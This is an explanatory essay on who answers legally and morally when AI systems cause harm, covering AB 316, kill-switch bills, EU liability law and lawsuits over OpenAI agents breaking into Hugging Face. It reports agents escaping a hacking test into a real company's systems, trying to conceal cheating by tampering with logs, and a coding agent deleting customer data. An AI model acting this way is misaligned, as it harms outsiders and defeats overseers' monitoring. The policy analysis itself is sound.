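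One objection to holding a firm responsible is that it feels no guilt and that any penalty falls on shareholders, staff or customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. This is more an objection to some penalties than to holding the firm responsible, since a firm can also apologise, change its rules or dismiss a manager. A more serious problem is that saying "the company takes responsibility" can protect the individuals inside it as effectively as saying "the model did it". Several departments approved Meta's guidelines, and blaming only Meta would spare everyone who signed off on them.

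The approach also works best when one organisation controls most of the conditions, as when a laboratory tests its own model. The PocketOS deletion involved four companies, and treating each as a single agent does not settle how to divide the blame among them.

#### Taking responsibility without fault

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) accepts that medical AI whose workings nobody can fully explain creates real gaps in responsibility. It proposes "shared responsibilization", in which the people and organisations involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault. Similarly, when a toddler knocks over a vase in a shop, the parent usually apologises and offers to pay, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented it.

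The idea is attractive because it avoids a search for someone to blame when there may be no one. It fits the duty to repair much better than it fits blame. For example, a hospital can tell a misdiagnosed patient what happened, pay for further treatment and look for the cause without anyone first proving negligence.

Its weakness is that it depends on people volunteering. A company that says it "takes full responsibility" can still decide what that includes. Air Canada promised Moffatt that it would update its chatbot but kept refusing the refund. A commitment is more convincing if the parties make it before anything goes wrong and say who will pay, how much, and who will explain the failure to the victim. Railway could have promised customers a maximum recovery time and compensation for missing it. Crane complained that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him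 whether it could recover the data.

#### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether every responsibility gap needs closing. He focuses on tragic choices, where important values conflict and every option wrongs or harms somebody. For example, a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years, whichever patient gets it.

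According to Danaher, people may cope with these choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the burden. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but passing it to a machine might remove some of it, because the machine feels no guilt. That would require people to accept that nobody deserves the blame for the particular choice. On this view, a responsibility gap can help the people who would otherwise have to choose.

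The hospital still has to decide how the machine will rank patients, so people still face part of the tragic choice, but earlier. That may be an improvement, because a committee can debate a general rule in public, without a dying patient in the room, and no single doctor has to bear the guilt for the result. But guilt is part of what makes people take such choices seriously, and if hospital staff no longer feel it, they might stop asking whether the hospital should buy a second ventilator.

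Danaher defends only some gaps, and that defense doesn't fit the failures described so far well. No important values were in conflict when an agent deleted a rental company's bookings, and deciding whether a chatbot should flirt with children is not a burden anyone needed to be spared. Even in the ventilator case, the gap worth welcoming concerns guilt over one patient's death. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Danaher distinguishes several kinds of gap, including accountability gaps, in which no one is there to give a public account of the harm. The dead patient's family could accept that no doctor was to blame and still want the hospital to tell them who wrote the ranking and why their relative came second.

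## Whether "the AI did it" works as a legal defence

Courts, unlike philosophers, can't leave open whether anyone deserves blame for what a machine did, because if no defendant pays for the harm, the victim bears the cost. The best-known attempt to shift responsibility to a chatbot is Air Canada's defence against Jake Moffatt's refund claim.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. The most famous statement of this defence is a paraphrase by Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". He called this "a remarkable submission". A BBC article later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis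 for state lawmakers, repeated the BBC's version.

Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". The airline also said Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's reply to the correct policy. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

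Air Canada would probably also have lost if a call-centre employee had promised the refund, because employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

In Germany, the Munich Regional Court reached a similar result in a case against Google. It ruled on 9 June 2026 that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results, are Google's own statements. A search engine is usually liable only in limited circumstances for the content of pages it links to, but a company has a much weaker defence for a statement it makes itself, even if no employee ever read it.

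Neither decision settles much beyond its own facts. The Canadian tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts, and the Munich court is a court of first instance. Both disputes also concerned words a company had shown to the public. Who should pay is less clear when an AI agent damages a stranger's property while doing something its owner never asked for.

### California's ban on the defence

California banned the "AI did it" defence before any company was known to have won with it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to civil lawsuits alleging that AI harmed the plaintiff. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

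The ban is narrower than it sounds, because defendants can still raise any other defence. The law specifically protects evidence on three subjects.

| Subject | What a defendant can still argue |
|---|---|
| Causation | The harm had another cause, or would have happened anyway |
| Foreseeability | No careful company would have expected this kind of failure |
| Fault of others | Somebody else was careless, such as a customer who removed a safety limit |

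Tesla blamed the driver in *Benavides*, a Florida case, and the jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the fault. AB 316 would not have barred that argument.

#### Losing the defence and winning the case

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs refrigeration equipment, and a cold-storage warehouse uses it. One night the agent switches off the cooling to save electricity. A florist who rents space in the warehouse loses flowers worth $40,000 and sues the developer for negligence.

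The developer's lawyers first argue that the agent made the decision by itself, and the judge strikes out that defence under AB 316. But the florist must still prove that the developer was careless, and the developer has good evidence that it wasn't. It had run the agent through 50,000 simulated nights without a shutdown. It had also sold the agent with a minimum cooling level that the software could not override. The warehouse's engineer removed that limit to cut the electricity bill, although the developer had warned against this in writing. The jury decides that the developer took reasonable care, so the developer pays nothing.

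The florist's best reply would be that, even after 50,000 nights without a shutdown, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000 nights, at 95 per cent confidence. If 1,000 warehouses use the agent, it works 365,000 nights a year and could cause up to 22 shutdowns in that time. The developer could therefore foresee that a shutdown might happen somewhere. The minimum cooling level matters so much to the developer's case because it was a sensible precaution against a failure that the developer could expect without knowing where or when it would happen.

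Small changes to the facts would change the result:

- If earlier customers had reported overnight shutdowns and the developer had ignored them, the florist would probably win.
- If both the developer and the warehouse were careless, the florist could collect the full $40,000 from either. California makes each party at fault liable for all of an economic loss, and the one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other.
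- If everybody was careful and the failure was of a kind that nobody could have expected, the florist would probably lose the negligence case against both.

If everyone was careful, the responsibility gap remains even with the autonomy defence banned, and the florist bears the loss. The florist could try a product liability claim, which does not always require showing that someone was careless, but it isn't settled when California courts will treat an AI system as a product.

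#### The argument over the bill

Supporters said the bill only stated the obvious. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) described AI systems as tools and said that any lawsuit over AI harm is about which people or companies should answer for it. The bill's sponsors also wanted to avoid a long wait. One sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, complained that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace.

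The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor, pointed out that an AI has no bank account or insurance. A victim who could blame only the AI would get nothing, and developers would have less reason to be careful. The letter compared a developer to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. The comparison makes AB 316 sound stricter than it is, because California makes owners pay for most dog bites even if they were careful.

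Two technology industry groups opposed the bill in the Assembly. Chamber of Progress objected that it restricted what defendants could argue before anybody had worked out when plaintiffs should be able to sue. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability. The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the grounds for liability and only removed a "theoretical defense", which nobody appeared to have used in California and which would probably fail.

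If the defence was likely to fail anyway, banning it mainly saves time. The committee's more ambitious reason for the ban was that it expected AI systems to eventually do things that their owners did not want and that nobody could trace to a design choice. It quoted another committee's view that defendants would then argue that the AI had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose".

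In June 2025, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told California's Senate Judiciary Committee that judges might read the bill as excluding evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The version the governor signed protects evidence on all three subjects. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, Senate amendments removed the opposition, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

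A company that can't argue "the AI acted autonomously" can still argue "nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do", often with the same evidence. Judges will have to separate the two arguments, so the institute's prediction that AB 316 would reduce litigation looks optimistic. The ban may still give courts better information, because a developer that wants to call a failure unforeseeable has to discuss its testing, its warnings and earlier complaints, which descriptions of the failure as automated leave out. Jurors may also blame the machine without prompting, as mock jurors did in the experiment on blame leakage.

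### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion

One lawsuit already relies on AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's computer crime law. LASST cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It wants a court order that forbids OpenAI and its agents to access other people's computers without permission, and isn't asking for money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

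Even if the judge accepts that AB 316 applies and removes the defence, LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because the computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes access to it. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since one of its teams saw warning signs in May and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. But knowing that agents have broken the rules of a test is different from knowing that they are inside another company's systems, which OpenAI says it discovered only on 20 July.

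AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's, so OpenAI could argue that the ban doesn't apply to this case.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. It alleges that the company tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state wants to make OpenAI change its business practices, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

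OpenAI's published account supports Bonta's claim about foreseeability better than LASST's claim about knowledge. The missing monitors and the early warning signs count against OpenAI, while the unknown flaws in its test environment count in its favour. If foreseeability becomes the central issue, the result may depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. OpenAI could hardly have predicted an attack on this particular company, but it could have predicted that models instructed to hack might damage something outside the test. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable.

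Another suit goes much further, seeking to stop development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to claim that nobody foresaw the danger, though they don't prove that any particular test was careless.

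### The FTC chairman's view that agents are tools

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, thinks much of the talk about rogue AI is wrong. At a Reuters event in Texas on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Ferguson said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" such tools, and he rejected the idea that they "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own".

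The FTC chairman said that in many of these cases, audit trails, which record a system's instructions and actions, show that the systems "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct" (quoted in Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion supports only part of this. The models had instructions to hack, but no known instruction to attack a real company. METR was one of the two groups that examined the agents' transcripts. Its president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

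About 93 per cent of the agents did not join the attack, which would be strange if the instructions alone explained it. The comparison is rough, because the agents may have had different tasks and many may never have had the opportunity to join. Painter also testified that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by trying to interfere with logs, which is a problem for anyone who relies on audit trails.

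Ferguson was speaking about "a lot" of cases, not all of them, and he could be right about other incidents, including the Australian one. But his reasoning could help the companies he wants to hold responsible. If a company is responsible because it gave the instruction, a company whose logs contain no such instruction has an excuse. It is safer to hold the company responsible for the permissions, tests and monitoring it chose, whether or not the agent did as it was told.

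The hammer comparison also places responsibility on the user rather than the manufacturer. A laboratory testing its own model is both, so the distinction doesn't matter there. But it matters a great deal when a small firm's coding agent deletes its customers' data, because the comparison makes the firm responsible and not the agent's developer. Ferguson took a similar view in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish the developer of a general-purpose tool just because other people could misuse it. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that the FTC cancelled the Rytr order once Ferguson was in charge.

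The FTC's legal powers don't depend on his theory. It can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. It can also act against companies that mislead their customers. Neither rule requires proof that somebody told an AI system to cause harm. The FTC could in principle act over careless testing even if every log showed the agents disobeying. It would have to show an injury to consumers, though, as well as to Hugging Face.

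Days after Ferguson's speech, news outlets reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported that the news came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, in the Milwaukee Sun, reported that the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

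An investigation could fill a gap in the public record, though it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The independent reviewers examined only one week in July, but the FTC can demand records from May and ask executives why they resumed the tests. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were in force. These logs would record the conditions people set as well as the instructions they gave.

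### Hacking law and the missing intent

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

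Replacing the AI agent with a human employee works as rhetoric because it adds a person with criminal intent. An employee who knowingly broke into another company's computers would have committed a crime, and the employer might have been guilty too. In the real case, the agent cannot legally commit a crime, and there is no sign that any employee intended the break-in.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff did not know about the break-in while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at" a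 charge under the present statute.

Charging the company instead of a person doesn't solve the problem, because a corporation's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. (*Scienter* is the legal term for guilty knowledge or intent.) American prosecutors have sometimes been able to combine what several employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where an appeals court allowed a jury to do this. That might help prosecutors with a company like OpenAI, where one team knew about the warning signs and others made the decisions. But the employees' combined knowledge still doesn't show that any of them intended a break-in.

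#### Whether recklessness is enough

Some lawyers think existing law reaches further. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about recklessly causing damage. The firm thinks a company that disables safeguards on a capable model while leaving it connected to outside networks could face charges, and that victims might be able to sue for damages.

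The obstacle is that the provision requires intentional access. It covers somebody who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* makes this point about every version of the offence that could apply, and concludes that "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone". A victim who sues for damages under the same act faces the same difficulty, because the right to sue depends on a violation of the act.

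Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could plausibly say it did not know this could happen. After several incidents, he thinks, another one is "at a minimum knowing". His argument is persuasive about negligence, since each incident makes the next easier to foresee. It is less persuasive about hacking, because a laboratory may know that one of its agents will probably break into something someday and still not intend access to any particular computer.

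#### What remains without a hacking charge

The gap in hacking law does not rule out other kinds of liability. Ohm told senators that state negligence and product liability law might apply, as might state and federal laws against unfair or deceptive practices. The fact that no human directed the attack helps OpenAI more under some of these laws than under others.

| Legal route | What somebody has to prove | How far "no human directed it" helps |
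|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | Intentional access without authorisation | Probably enough to defeat the charge |
| California's computer crime law | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it, without permission | May help to rebut knowledge, though AB 316 could bar autonomy as a defence |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Little, if a careful company would have expected such harm |
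| FTC unfairness rule | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Little, because the rule doesn't ask about intent |

The gap is therefore widest in criminal law. This matters even though victims can bring civil claims, because a prosecutor can act when the victim prefers not to sue. Hugging Face, for example, may have good business reasons to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI.

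Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned of a wider gap: an AI agent might do something for which a person would face prosecution, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg. His warning probably goes too far for the July intrusion, given the evidence of carelessness. It fits a case where the developer was careful and the harm was of a new kind, like the florist's loss when nobody could have expected the failure.

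These gaps matter more because the Trump administration is relying on liability instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Liability gives labs a reason to be careful only where somebody can win a case against them. Ohm asked senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under such a rule, a court would not need to find a person who intended or could have foreseen the harm.

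### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union has adopted something close to this for a limited range of harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer as the manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

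Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts deciding this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive comes much closer than AB 316 to ruling out the argument that the AI acted by itself, because a company can't escape liability by showing that it tested the product carefully.

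The directive also addresses the fact that the company holds most of the evidence. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose what it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Moffatt did not need this help because he had a screenshot of the conversation, but someone hurt by a machine would need it if the logs were on the manufacturer's servers.

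Manufacturers keep one defence that resembles a responsibility gap. They can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is what anyone in the world could have known, regardless of what the company's staff knew, so published research on reward hacking would count against a developer who had never read it. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances.

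The directive covers few harms. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property or data used only for work doesn't count. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive because it is a company, nor could Moffatt, because he lost only money. A woman rejected by a biased hiring algorithm would also need to rely on a different law.

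The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims like these, which usually require proof of fault. Even if a victim proves that a company broke its duties, a company that says "the AI did it" can argue that the breach did not cause the AI's output. The proposal's main measure would have let courts presume that the company's fault caused the output, unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

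The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must therefore rely mostly on national law, which differs among the 27 member states. A victim in one country may have to prove how a company's mistake led to a particular output, while a court elsewhere may infer that connection.

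## How the account of a failure shapes proposed rules

Courts mostly apply laws that existed before the failure, but legislators can write new ones. The rules they propose depend partly on what they think went wrong. A legislator who believes that a model overpowered its makers will probably want a way to switch it off. One who believes that a company ran a careless test has more reason to want rules for testing.

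### Stone's theory of causal stories

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people treat a hardship as bad luck until somebody persuades them that human action caused it and could change it. Rival groups therefore compete to explain the same harm. The explanation that wins acceptance affects who has to stop what they are doing, who pays the victims and who gets the authority to fix the problem.

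Stone sorted explanations by whether anybody guided the action and whether anybody wanted the result. In an accident, nobody guided the action or wanted the result. In a mechanical story, somebody wanted the result and got it through a machine, or through people who behaved like one. In a story of carelessness, which Stone called "inadvertent" cause, people acted deliberately but did not want the harm. In a story of intent, people acted deliberately and either wanted the harm or knew it would follow. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on the theory, gives floods as an example of accident and companies that put profit ahead of pollution control as an example of intent.

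| Kind of story | AI example | Who should act | Remedy that seems fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | "The model went rogue" | Whoever can contain the damage | Emergency powers, help for victims |
| Mechanical effect | The FTC chairman's view that agents do what people instruct them to do | The person who gave the instruction | Penalties for that person |
| Carelessness | OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the monitors it already had | The company | Testing standards, audits, liability |
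| Intent | Users asked Grok for illegal images | Police and prosecutors | Criminal charges |

Stone's examples of accidents included bad weather, earthquakes and machines that run amok. Stories about rogue AI fit this category less well, because many people who tell them also say that the model had a goal and schemed to reach it. In these stories the model is at fault and there is nobody to punish, so the obvious response is to stop the model.

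New facts can also change which kind of account fits a failure. OpenAI's July post about the Hugging Face intrusion read mostly like an accident report, and its August report added that monitors were missing and that a warning never reached the right people. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported in late September, based on company emails, that executives had pressed for faster testing and that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the intrusion. If that report is right, the intrusion is better described as a result of carelessness than as an accident.

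Stone also discussed explanations that attribute a failure to a complex system, in which many parts interact and no single person controls the result. She thought these explanations were of little use in politics because they leave nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, four companies each controlled some of the conditions, and a senator can more easily hold a hearing about a rogue model than about a token with too many permissions.

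### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had called its models "hyperfocused". Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that one of the models "recently went rogue". Reuters used the same phrase that morning in Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

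These are the main provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026):

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Systems | AI developed with more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices |
| Companies | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Standing duties | Keep the ability to stop the system, cut off users or shut it down, and report an incident within 15 days of learning of it |
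| Emergency power | The Department of Homeland Security can order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| After an order | The company preserves the model's weights and activity records and warns users, and the department checks that it complied |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

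The department could use its emergency power after any of four kinds of incident: interference with an instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The penalties would weigh more heavily on companies with less revenue. A company earning $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower maximum would exceed its daily revenue. A company earning $20 billion would take in about $55 million a day and might rather pay $20 million than switch off its main product.

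The bill also sets no penalty for the harm itself. Under the bill, a company whose model caused a disaster would owe nothing if it had a working off switch, reported on time and obeyed any order. The victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Read literally, it depends on what a company earned from the same system in the previous calendar year. A model released in July 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill could not cover it before January 2027, and the developer might have replaced it by then. A court could read the clause to include a company's whole line of models, and the department could change the definition by rule.

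In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. He would have more influence then, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

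A separate Senate bill has also stalled. In September, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

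### Klonick's case for other remedies

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Klonick argued that a kill switch solves "the problem of the too-powerful machine", the problem OpenAI had described. In her view, the problems the intrusion exposed were instead that a company had disabled its own safeguards and harmed an outsider, and that no law clearly required it to answer for that. She wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how labs test and contain their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests. She wrote that people can support all of these if they believe AI companies are "ordinary firms that cut corners", even if they don't believe models are about to go rogue.

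Klonick also worried that a poor choice would last. Her example was the law behind website cookie notices, which almost nobody thinks is effective and which legislators have found very hard to replace. She added that the government already had a kind of kill switch, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

The bill is partly similar to her remedies, because it also requires incident reports. It lets the department demand documents and testimony as well, which would make the department a forum in Bovens's sense. The public would see little of this information, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws and the department would have to report to Congress only after issuing an emergency order.

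An off switch can also be useful whoever is to blame. A factory needs an emergency stop button whether the danger comes from a badly designed machine or a careless worker. But somebody has to know when to press it. OpenAI had not turned on the monitors and found out too late, so a switch alone would have done little good.

Klonick's point about export controls supports the bill more than it counts against it. She cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that using export law this way raises serious due-process problems. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't answer within five days. The order would stay in force during that time. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

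Her argument is strongest against a clause she didn't quote, which counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* pointed out that it may not qualify under the bill it helped inspire. Rep. Ted Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to the problems the intrusion caused.

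Government lawyers could argue that the exemption does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment that OpenAI controlled. But the bill does not define "other structured testing." It also covers only companies that offer the system to others, and one of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased.

Exempting tests makes sense because developers provoke bad behaviour in them on purpose. If every result counted as an incident, developers would have a reason to test less. Congress could avoid discouraging tests and still cover a case like July's by ending the exemption when a system reaches an outsider's computers.

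### What incident-reporting laws cover

Klonick also claimed, more broadly, that most existing and proposed rules do not apply at all to models that laboratories use internally. Three laws on incident reporting offer mixed support for this claim.

| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reports | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries |
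| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Closely modelled on California's law |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | From December 2027 for most high-risk systems, under a delay that negotiators agreed in May 2026 | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The act exempts most testing before release |

Klonick is right about Article 73, which is also limited to high-risk systems such as hiring software. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. That duty is closer to the Hugging Face case, but it may not cover an unreleased model either.

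She is wrong about SB 53 as written, because California lawmakers did consider internal use. But they defined reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion physically hurt nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their cheating in a test designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. But the law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that this requirement does not apply.

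A rival federal bill comes closer to covering the intrusion. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident without requiring, as California does, that somebody be hurt (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

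As introduced, that bill would also stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, Broadband Breakfast reported. In November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal ones, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

A tight deadline would not have brought out the July news sooner, because OpenAI published its first post a day after it made the connection to Hugging Face. Reports on the May warning signs or the 5 July security incident would have been more valuable, and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason. SB 53 was already in force but probably didn't require OpenAI to report either one, since nobody had been hurt.

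### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

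- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

The accord also directs companies to prevent their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause with the testing incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The clause makes companies responsible for preventing such incidents, so in Stone's terms it treats them as carelessness. The accord's controls apply during training, before a model has any customers, so the accord is more likely to cover internal tests than the AI Kill Switch Act is.

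Independent audits and tighter internal controls resemble two of Klonick's remedies, but the accord does not legally require companies to adopt them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

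Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the reporters that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate. Robin Jia, who also teaches there, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith. The board committees could make a difference inside a company, since directors can question and dismiss executives, but a victim such as Hugging Face would have no right to question anyone or even to see the auditor's report.

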